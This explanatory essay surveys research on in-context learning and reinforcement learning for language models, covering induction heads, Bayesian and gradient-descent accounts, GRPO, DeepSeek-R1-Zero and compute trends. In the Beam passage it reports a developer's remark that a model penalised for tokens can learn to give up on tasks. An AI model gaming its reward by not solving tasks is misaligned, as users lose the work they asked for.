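This partly answers Sutton's complaint that nothing in a language model's training can count as the truth. Gwern writes, "For a language model, the truth is that which keeps on predicting well". Accurate descriptions of the world tend to agree while errors vary from writer to writer, so a model of how things really work helps predict many texts. The answer fails where many writers share the same mistake.

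DeepMind found that RL on related tasks can teach a network with a memory to learn. Gwern also quotes Matthew Botvinick's remark about this effect, "You can't stop it", and argues that training such a network on related tasks can have the same effect when the objective is prediction instead of reward.

Gwern used to doubt that training a model to predict text would produce intelligence in practice. The claim that perfect prediction requires understanding seemed "logically impeccable" but too much like a magic trick, because other procedures that would produce intelligence in theory need impossibly large computers. Training might also have required more text than exists, or stalled once the model had learned surface patterns. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because its prediction error fell about as far as earlier trends had implied, and the ability to learn from a prompt improved as the error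 fell.

Many researchers were less impressed by GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls a consensus that it was a disappointing result for a model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Critics pointed out that on many individual tasks, the benefit of adding examples had almost levelled off by the time models reached GPT-3's size. One sceptical forum post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument and rejected it. It predicted that larger models would produce more text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Models have since become much better at reasoning than the post predicted. But developers also trained the best of them with RL, so we can't tell from their success how far prediction alone would have got.

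In later forum discussions, some people argued that in-context learning need not take as much data as pretraining, because it is an ability the model acquires and not the algorithm that produced it. GPT-3 was pretrained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, but a large enough model could in principle read a new scientific paper and be ready to write the next one in the same context. Even people who raised this possibility thought size alone was unlikely to produce it.

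Few people hold the strongest form of the view, that RL isn't needed at all. Gwern said GPT-3 was "a big part" of the route to general intelligence but "not the whole picture", and borrowed AI researcher Yann LeCun's image of prediction from raw data as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and RL as the cherry on top. Gwern expected developers to build large predictors into RL agents. Brown and colleagues also had reservations about pretraining, which gives every token equal weight although some matter far more than others. They suggested that a useful assistant may be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. The disagreement with Sutton is therefore mostly about how much each kind of learning should contribute and which should come first.

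### What GPT-3 did with examples

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone, with an instruction and one example, and with as many examples as would usefully fit in the prompt. The weights stayed the same throughout, so any difference between the columns below comes from the prompt.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
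| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA, scored by word overlap) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

GPT-3's score of 71.2% on TriviaQA equalled or beat the best scores from models that were fine-tuned for the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. These were remarkable results in 2020 for a model that nobody had trained on these tasks.

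The examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. They added 7 points on general knowledge questions, where the answers had to come from pretraining because the example questions didn't contain them. The gain was 59 points on the inserted symbols task, where the model has to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" back into "succession". Brown and colleagues took the larger gain as a sign that GPT-3 really learned the task from the prompt, because it could hardly do the task without examples. The exercise is also unlikely to appear in ordinary text, although they couldn't rule that out. But GPT-3 almost never managed to reverse the letters of a word, however many examples it had.

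GPT-3's results on arithmetic were similarly mixed. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. It had not simply memorised the answers, because a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit problems, and its errors included failing to carry a 1. But it had learned a partial and unreliable version of the procedure for addition, since its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 10% with five.

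The trend with size mattered more to the argument than any one score. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the model, down to 125 million weights, and averaged results over 42 benchmarks. As the models got larger, accuracy rose faster when the prompt included examples than when it didn't, which suggests that larger models were better at learning from the prompt as well as knowing more. But on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one implies the other, even the largest version did little better than chance.

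*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) measures the ability more precisely. The models saw pairs of numbers from an unknown curve and had to predict its height at a new point. The curves were drawn at random from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Some of these distributions produce smooth curves and others jagged ones. When the type of distribution is known, a standard statistical method called Gaussian-process regression shows roughly how well anyone could predict such curves. At the other end, a crude learner could repeat the value of the earlier point closest to the new one.

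The main tests used versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, and up to 49 examples in the prompt. The models' errors were well below those of the crude method and approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of examples grew. They did no worse on problems with four input numbers than on problems with one. The two larger models beat the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. None of the models tested was near the frontier, and some of the comparison models had been through instruction training, so the experiment is better evidence that the ability exists than of how the models acquired it.

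### Induction heads: continuing a pattern

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network whose structure helps explain how learning is possible without changing the weights. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feedforward block. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them, with closer matches counting for more. The feedforward block then transforms the result. The network's weights fix how the heads compare tokens, but the information the heads collect depends on the text.

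The simplest known mechanism for in-context learning uses two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Oduya" and, a page later, the word "Mrs" appears again. In an earlier layer, one head has added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Oduya" is marked as having followed "Mrs". In a later layer, a second head attends to the token marked this way and raises the probability that "Oduya" comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call this second head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It works on any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training, so it applies a general rule to the context rather than recalling a stored fact.

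To complete "one fep, many" from the example of tam and tamoni, the model has to reuse the ending with a different stem, which literal copying can't do. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic propose that the same circuit also does approximate matching. It finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one in some respect, then continues with something similar to what followed that passage. In larger models, they found heads that copied repeated text and also took part in more abstract pattern-matching.

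The bolder hypothesis in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The researchers studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which this measure improved sharply and induction heads formed. When they altered the network's design so that the heads could form earlier, the improvement came earlier too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

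This is strong causal evidence for small models without feedforward blocks, but for large models the evidence is mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, and something else that develops in the same phase could be responsible. Their measure also covers more than learning a task from examples. The 500th token is easier to predict than earlier ones partly because the text has already introduced its names and subject.

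### Bayesian inference: working out which task it is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, approach the subject from the training data. In their account, every document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for instance, a name often comes before a nationality and then an occupation. A model that predicts documents well must infer the concept from the first few sentences. When someone later gives it a prompt made of examples, it makes the same inference:

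P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts that the model has learned. Suppose the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Suppose also that there are only two concepts, one pairing names with nationalities and the other pairing names with occupations, and that the model initially gives them equal probability. If each example is four times as likely under the nationality concept, then after two examples the odds favor that concept by 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the model outputs "Polish" with probability 0.9 under the nationality concept and never under the other, its overall probability of outputting "Polish" is 0.94 × 0.9, or about 0.85. A third example would raise the odds to 64 to 1. On this account, in-context learning takes few examples because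 the model only has to identify which of the concepts it has already learned fits them.

A prompt of this kind is unlike ordinary text, since real biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still makes the best possible predictions, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps take away. They also proved that longer examples help, so both the inputs and the answers are useful to the model.

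To test the theory, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks to predict it. The networks could then learn from examples in a prompt, although nobody had trained them on prompts. They lost this ability when the training text came from a single concept or when it contained every possible transition between tokens in random order. The training text therefore had to contain a variety of coherent documents, as the argument from prediction implies. Larger transformers also learned better from the prompt, even when they were no better at predicting the training text. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, increasing the number of layers from 12 to 16 raised in-context accuracy from 81% to 85% but left the prediction error on new text unchanged.

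But in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the original five. The proof assumes that the training data includes the right concept. Training on only five concepts also does little to push a network toward anything more general. Still, if large models work this way, the examples in a prompt select a skill that the model already learned in pretraining.

### Gradient descent: fitting a rule to the examples

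In a third account, the network fits a rule to the examples as it reads them. Most neural network training uses gradient descent, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Several researchers have shown that a transformer can carry out the same calculation on the contents of its prompt without changing its own weights.

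Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the number 3. The rule is to double the input, so the answer is 6. An ordinary learner could look for a rule of the form y = wx by starting from w = 0 and reducing half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

The slope of this error is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10, which equals −10 at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes w from 0 to 1. The prediction for 3 is then 1 × 3 = 3, which is halfway to the right answer.

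An attention head can get the same number without ever computing w. It compares the query with each example by multiplying their inputs, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then adds up the examples' outputs, 2 and 4, in those proportions, and scales the total by 0.1:

0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 0.1 × 30 = 3

The match is exact for any set of examples. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 sets w to the learning rate times the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its output. Multiplying w by the query gives the attention formula.

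More layers can act as more steps. After the first step, the rule y = 1x accounts for 1 of the first output and 2 of the second, which leaves 1 and 2 unexplained. If the layer subtracts the explained part from each output, the next layer can use the remainders to add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5. A third step gives 5.25, and further steps approach 6.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for "linear" attention, which leaves out a step that standard transformers use to make the proportions add up to 1. They then checked whether training would find the solution unaided. They trained a single layer on a stream of randomly generated regression problems, never repeating one, and rewarded nothing except accurate prediction of the last output. The layer's error matched that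 of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out on paper. They expected this to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in real language models.

Full transformers seem to use a better method than plain gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained a standard 16-layer transformer on similar problems with eight input numbers and no noise. Its predictions were much closer to those of ordinary least squares, which calculates the best-fitting rule exactly, than to those of a single gradient step. In the example above, least squares gives w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2, which leads to the correct answer, 6. Shallower networks behaved more like gradient descent. When the data were noisy, large networks moved towards the predictions of Bayesian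 statistics, so this account and that of Xie and colleagues can describe the same network.

Later work has widened the range of possible methods. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) finds that transformers can converge faster than gradient descent normally does. Second-order methods also use the rate at which the slope changes. In the example, the slope changes by 5 for each unit of w, so dividing 10 by 5 gives w = 2 in one step. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth and feedforward blocks allow a much richer class of algorithms than copying or gradient descent, with the inference spread over many layers.

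These experiments support the claim that a network can acquire a learning algorithm without reward, since every network described here learned by reducing its prediction error. But the regression networks were trained only on regression problems, so their results show what a transformer can learn, but don't establish how much of that a model learns from ordinary text.

### Learning a task or recognising one

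The most serious objection is that in-context learning only selects among tasks that the model already knows. In a 2022 experiment, Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, so a prompt might mark a glowing film review as "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports that this made little difference to performance. If wrong labels do so little harm, the models can't have been learning from the prompt which labels go with which reviews. They apparently recognised a sentiment task from the kind of text and the available answers, then relied on what they already knew about sentiment.

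This would undermine the third step of the argument from prediction, because needing only a few examples is much less impressive if a system is choosing from a list rather than learning. It would also limit what in-context learning could do in place of RL, because advocates of RL care most about abilities that are not in the training data.

In controlled experiments, small networks can both learn a new pattern from context and recognize one from training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated by a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. A network can predict the next symbol by counting what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain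 produced the sequence and use the probabilities it has stored for that chain. This second method needs less text but doesn't work for a new chain.

The network's method depended on how many chains it had trained on. With fewer than about 94, it learned to recognise them and failed on new ones. With more, it developed an induction head that counts, and handled new chains as well as possible. But over a wide range above 94, the network lost this general ability if training went on long enough, and switched to recognition, which predicts the training chains better. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains, when the network no longer has room to store them.

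They also traced the circuit responsible for recognition. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, the second averages these codes into a "task vector" that identifies the chain, and the last feedforward block uses the vector to look up that chain's probabilities. When they inserted the task vector from one sequence while the network was processing another, the network made predictions for the wrong chain. Yet the same circuit could generalise to new chains if it had enough capacity and was trained on enough chains. Finding a task vector inside a large language model would therefore not settle whether the model is learning or recognising.

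The results support the idea that varied training data pushes a network towards general methods, but they also give reason to doubt that size alone is enough. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, a larger task vector or a deeper final block greatly increased the number of chains it could store. A bigger network can take longer to generalise unless its training data also becomes more varied. The figures of 94 and 7,000 come from these tiny networks, and nobody has a comparable count of the tasks in web text.

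The main reply to Min and colleagues is that larger language models do follow changed labels. Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the reversed labels should keep its usual score, and one that follows them should score below 50%. With 16 examples of each class, small models' scores barely changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about chance. The score of one of its successors, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its answers would have given 9.7%, so it followed the new labels most of the time.

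Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar". Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while large ones did only slightly worse. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored near chance, and only the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

The PaLM results matter most here, because PaLM had only been pretrained. When every label in the prompt was reversed, its accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, so training on prediction alone had produced a model that could follow examples that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. Versions that Google had also trained to follow instructions did better with "foo" and "bar" as labels, but their accuracy didn't fall below chance when the labels were reversed. The extra training made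 them better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones.

A critic can still describe this as recognition. Reversing an answer is a familiar operation, and a model that treats "foo" as another name for "negative" could already detect negative reviews. Wei and colleagues found that large models could also sort lists of numbers by an arbitrary linear rule, which is harder to explain as recognition. The random curves that Akata and colleagues used are harder still, because no model could have stored them all in advance. Pretraining can give a model general knowledge of how curves behave and a way of fitting them, but the model then learns the particular curve from the prompt. The dispute is now largely about what to call "new", and the standard that some critics apply would exclude much human learning too. Brown and colleagues remark that it isn't clear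 what people learn from scratch either.

A model's prior expectations still affect how well it learns, and further training can change them. Akata and colleagues found that their models tended to expect curves that vary over short distances. They then trained small additions to the weights on smooth curves, using either supervised fine-tuning on the correct values or RL with a reward for being close to them. Both methods shifted the models' expectations toward smooth curves. There was some evidence that RL gave the more general improvement, but supervised fine-tuning also worked, and it is the same kind of prediction training that produced the ability to learn in context.

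These results don't show that prediction can supply much of what RL was for, because in every case someone put correct or deliberately altered answers into the prompt. In-context learning from examples is therefore mainly an alternative to supervised fine-tuning, which also starts from answers. RL is most useful when nobody has the answers and the learner must find them by trial and error. A chemist looking for a better catalyst, for example, has no examples of it to put in a prompt. To replace RL in such cases, a model with fixed weights would have to improve from the results of its own attempts, and being able to continue patterns does not guarantee that it can.

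## The view that prediction comes first and reinforcement learning builds on it

Most developers of frontier models combine pretraining on prediction, reinforcement learning (RL) and in-context learning. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and some chance of behaving well, and RL makes successful behaviour more frequent. In-context learning then adapts the trained model to each user's task. On this view, Sutton is right that a system has to learn from the results of its actions, but wrong that it should start that way rather than with prediction.

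### Why reward needs a starting point

Suppose a model must choose between two answers and picks the right one with probability p. It computes p from an adjustable number z, the logit, by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so raising z makes the right answer more likely. For a language model, each new token is an action, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) gives the policy gradient as

∇J(θ) = E[Σ R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

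Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, only the right attempts change the weights. Each right attempt pushes z up by 1 − p, and a fraction p of all attempts are right, so the average push is p(1 − p). In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the right answer every time, so the push is always 1 − p.

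At p = 0.2, the push is 0.16 for RL and 0.8 for supervised fine-tuning, so RL learns more slowly but still learns. At p = 0.001, the figures are about 0.001 and 1. RL's weak push also keeps p low for longer, which in turn keeps the push weak. If training follows the average push in very small steps, RL takes about 155 times as long to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.001 as from p = 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning takes less than 4 times as long.

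Long answers make this worse. A solution with ten steps, each with an even chance of being right, succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular three-token answer about once in 125 trillion attempts. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself. Its opponent was always as weak as it was, so it won about as often as it lost from the first game, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed.

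Pretraining raises p high enough for reward to work. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024, which suggests that RL fails when the base model is below a minimum level of ability.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train its R1 models. The settings below are for R1-Zero and come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

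1. The current model writes a group of 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer. The reward adds a score for getting the right result to a score for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format scores are equal. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
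4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The algorithm changes the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
5. Two brakes keep the change small. One looks at the ratio ρ between an answer's new probability and its old one, and maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). Once ρ has moved further than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving further gains nothing. The other brake is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model.
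6. The updated model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

The previous standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the value function that Sutton's account relies on. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which takes much less memory and computation but assigns credit crudely. It reinforces a mistake halfway through a successful answer as much as the step that corrected it. Useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they occur more often in correct answers.

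If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This happens to about 98% of groups when p is 0.001 and to fewer than 3% when p is 0.2.

GRPO also has biases. The original version averages over the tokens in each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed this averaging and the division by the standard deviation. Their version stopped the model from writing longer and longer wrong answers.

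### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed

Until early 2025, developers usually gave a model supervised fine-tuning before RL. DeepSeek skipped that step with R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and rewarded only correct results and correct formatting.

The revised paper reports that the model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the average first published in January 2025 as 71.0%. Nobody had shown the model how to reason at length, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check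 its work and try alternatives. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

R1-Zero is good evidence that RL can greatly improve a model's reasoning without worked solutions to copy. But the base model could already solve some of the problems, so RL had successes to reinforce. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "aha moments", in which a model stops to reconsider, before any RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) repeated the approach on a range of base models and found large gains, which depended partly on what each model could already do. It argues that RL did more than reorder answers the base models could already give, though other researchers dispute this.

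R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and was weak at writing and general questions. To address these problems, DeepSeek began training R1 with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples, followed by RL. It then did more fine-tuning, partly on selected answers from the model itself, and a second round of RL.

### RL's growing share of the work

R1's RL used little computing power compared with its pretraining. Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training work on several open models, collected figures for later models in a December 2026 lecture (*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*). The figures are in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran.

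| Model | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, Reflection AI (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times (estimate) |

The ratios overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because chips spend much of an RL run generating attempts, which uses less of their capacity. Even so, the change since R1 is very large. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam's developers ran more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 chips. They also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Reflection's chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, said that a model trained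 naively in this way "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses the fewest tokens. He said a very large amount of RL avoided the problem.

Lambert cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while RL and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%. These outside estimates cover whole companies, so they don't give the proportions for any one model.

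### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended the combined approach in a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). His position goes back to 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The document argues that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors: computing power, plenty of varied data, long and stable training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal is another.

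Amodei argues that RL now scales as pretraining did, with scores rising roughly with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. He says Anthropic sees this on mathematics competitions and a wide variety of other tasks. He gives no figures, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from its RL.

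Amodei also expects RL to generalise as pretraining did. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by fitting a rough line. In his view, RL began with similarly narrow tasks, from mathematics competitions, and is now spreading to code and many other areas. He thinks developers need to cover only enough skills for the model to generalise, not every skill.

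Amodei explains why models need trillions of words when people manage with far fewer by pointing out that a network, unlike a person, inherits nothing from evolution. He therefore places both pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A context of a million tokens can hold what would take someone days or weeks to read, and the model adapts to it quickly. He thinks broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he isn't sure. His main technical doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

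The analogy makes the amount of training data less surprising, but it doesn't show that the combination will be enough. Evolution and lifetime learning let people keep improving at a job for years, and something "between" the two could lack an important part of either.

Patel had already raised this difficulty in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for RL environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 is a reasonable answer to the first point, since varied practice may produce a general ability to learn. Teaching a common skill once can also be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers, but gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether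 a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a training run for each. For such work, Amodei's case depends on in-context learning, however well RL scales.

### How much one reward can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that RL can scale efficiently. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that a model gets a token's worth of information from every token in pretraining, while RL on checkable tasks may take thousands or even millions of tokens to yield a single bit.

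One bit is in fact the most that a pass-or-fail reward can carry. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time (p = 0.5), 0.72 bits when p = 0.2, and 0.011 bits when p = 0.001, since failure is then almost certain in advance. By contrast, a model that gave the correct next token a probability of 0.001 gets about 10 bits from seeing it. In Beam's run, each attempt took up to about four minutes of one chip's time.

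Logarithmic gains are also expensive. Patel quotes Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, that RL would need "something like a 1,000,000x scale-up" to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Patel adds that RLVR had no well-established public trend like the one for pretraining. Ord's estimate therefore extrapolates from very few points, but simple arithmetic supports the concern about cost. If a developer starts with R1's proportions, 100 units of pretraining and 5 of RL, multiplying the RL by 20 raises the total from 105 to 200, which is less than double. Doing it again raises the total to 2,100. RL could grow cheaply while it was a small part of the budget, but it no longer is for models like Beam. Further gains of the same size will need better methods or much more money.

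### Why RL did better than expected

By September 2026, RL had exceeded the industry's expectations of a year earlier. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked three researchers why: John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") summarises their answers in Chinese.

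Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage before RL in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He said this takes the model 80% of the way to the state it reaches after RL. In the earlier calculation, mid-training raises p, so RL starts where its gradient is strong.

His other explanation addresses Ord's point about information. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of an example, and most of those tokens reflect wording choices that don't affect whether the solution works. RL provides only one bit, but that bit records whether the solution works. Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, similarly compares perhaps a terabit of weights with the gigabit or megabit of data in later training. If pretraining has already supplied the knowledge, a small amount of information may be enough to change how the model uses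 it. O'Neill said that RL changes the weights very little, which protects a model's general abilities but also limits how much new knowledge RL can add.

Arguments about signal and noise warrant caution because they can explain a result afterwards without being much use for forecasting it. Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, people expected prediction to fail for the same reason, since the important parts of a text contribute so little to the total error, but it worked.

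O'Neill compared RL's progress to a series of sudden transitions. A model may go from solving a task 0.5% of the time to 90%, but averaging over dozens of tasks smooths out these jumps. The formula p(1 − p) implies a similar pattern, since the push is about 50 times stronger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.005. The formula also suggests why early results could look discouraging, since a model makes almost no visible progress on a task just below the threshold.

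Schulman said that training on tasks with checkable answers also improves models on tasks that are harder to check, and that nobody had reason to expect this. His account is support from outside Anthropic for Amodei's claim about generalisation, although neither of them gave measurements. Schulman also said that RL makes models less varied, and that their stories keep returning to the same themes and characters' names.

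### Necessity or convenience

Competing companies would be unlikely to spend so much on RL if they knew of a cheaper way to get the same result. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from RL and other post-training. This is strong evidence that RL was useful. But SemiAnalysis also says that OpenAI had problems with pretraining during that period, so it relied on RL partly because of those problems.

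A large share of computing is even weaker evidence that RL is necessary, because an inefficient method needs more computing to achieve the same thing. To measure what RL contributes, researchers would have to vary how they divide a fixed budget between the two stages, as one study of chess has done. Some of the improvement credited to RL may also come from the work of human experts. Patel quotes Millidge's description of billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions, answers and examples of reasoning for models to learn from, and a developer could use much of that material without RL.

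The case for pretraining is more secure than the case for RL, because RL on a language model depends on pretraining, and a pretrained model can already do a good deal without RL. It remains uncertain how much of RL's contribution another method could supply. Interconnects describes a 2026 recipe in which developers use RL to train specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A general model then writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. The general model gets feedback on every token and needs no reward at this stage, although the specialists needed rewards for their own training.

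The same applies to mid-training if its synthetic reasoning comes from models that have been through RL. A developer could then skip the RL stage and still depend on RL done by someone else. A fair test would need a base model trained on no such material, and Lambert doubts that one still exists, even inside the laboratories.

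## Can a model with fixed weights learn from reward in its context?

Researchers have trained networks specifically to learn from reward while their weights stay fixed, at first on toy problems and more recently starting from language models. It is much less clear that an ordinary language model learns from reward when someone puts its past attempts and their scores into the prompt.

### Why a learner has to explore

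Suppose two slot machines each pay one coin or nothing. Machine A pays with probability 0.5 and machine B with probability 0.6, but the player doesn't know these probabilities. Researchers call such problems multi-armed bandits. A greedy player tries each machine once and then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A pays and B doesn't. B's average is then 0, and A's stays above 0 because A has paid once, so the player never goes back to B. Over the next 500 pulls, the player wins about 50 fewer coins on average than by playing B.

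The greedy player can also get stuck on A, the worse machine, if both machines fail at first. It then picks at random until one of them pays, and stays with that one. That machine is A in 5 cases out of 11, which adds another 0.09 to the chance of getting stuck on A.

A better player takes into account how little one failure proves. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, calculates how likely each possible payout rate is for each machine, given the results so far. It then draws one rate at random for each machine from these probabilities and plays the machine with the higher draw. If the player starts by treating all payout rates as equally likely, then after one success on A and one failure on B there is still a 1 in 6 chance that B is better, so Thompson sampling plays B with that probability. As results accumulate, the draws cluster around the true rates and the player settles on B. Another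 method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each machine's average, with a larger bonus for machines the player has rarely tried.

### Networks trained by reward to learn from reward

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used RL to train a network that could then learn new tasks by itself. The network was recurrent, meaning it read its input one step at a time and carried a memory forward. At each step it received the current state, its last action, the reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. It spent several episodes on one randomly chosen task before moving to another. Its memory carried over between episodes of the same task, but the researchers cleared it when the task changed.

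The "slow" RL algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task. This encourages exploration. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network can collect more reward in later episodes if it identifies the task quickly. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network learns by updating its memory.

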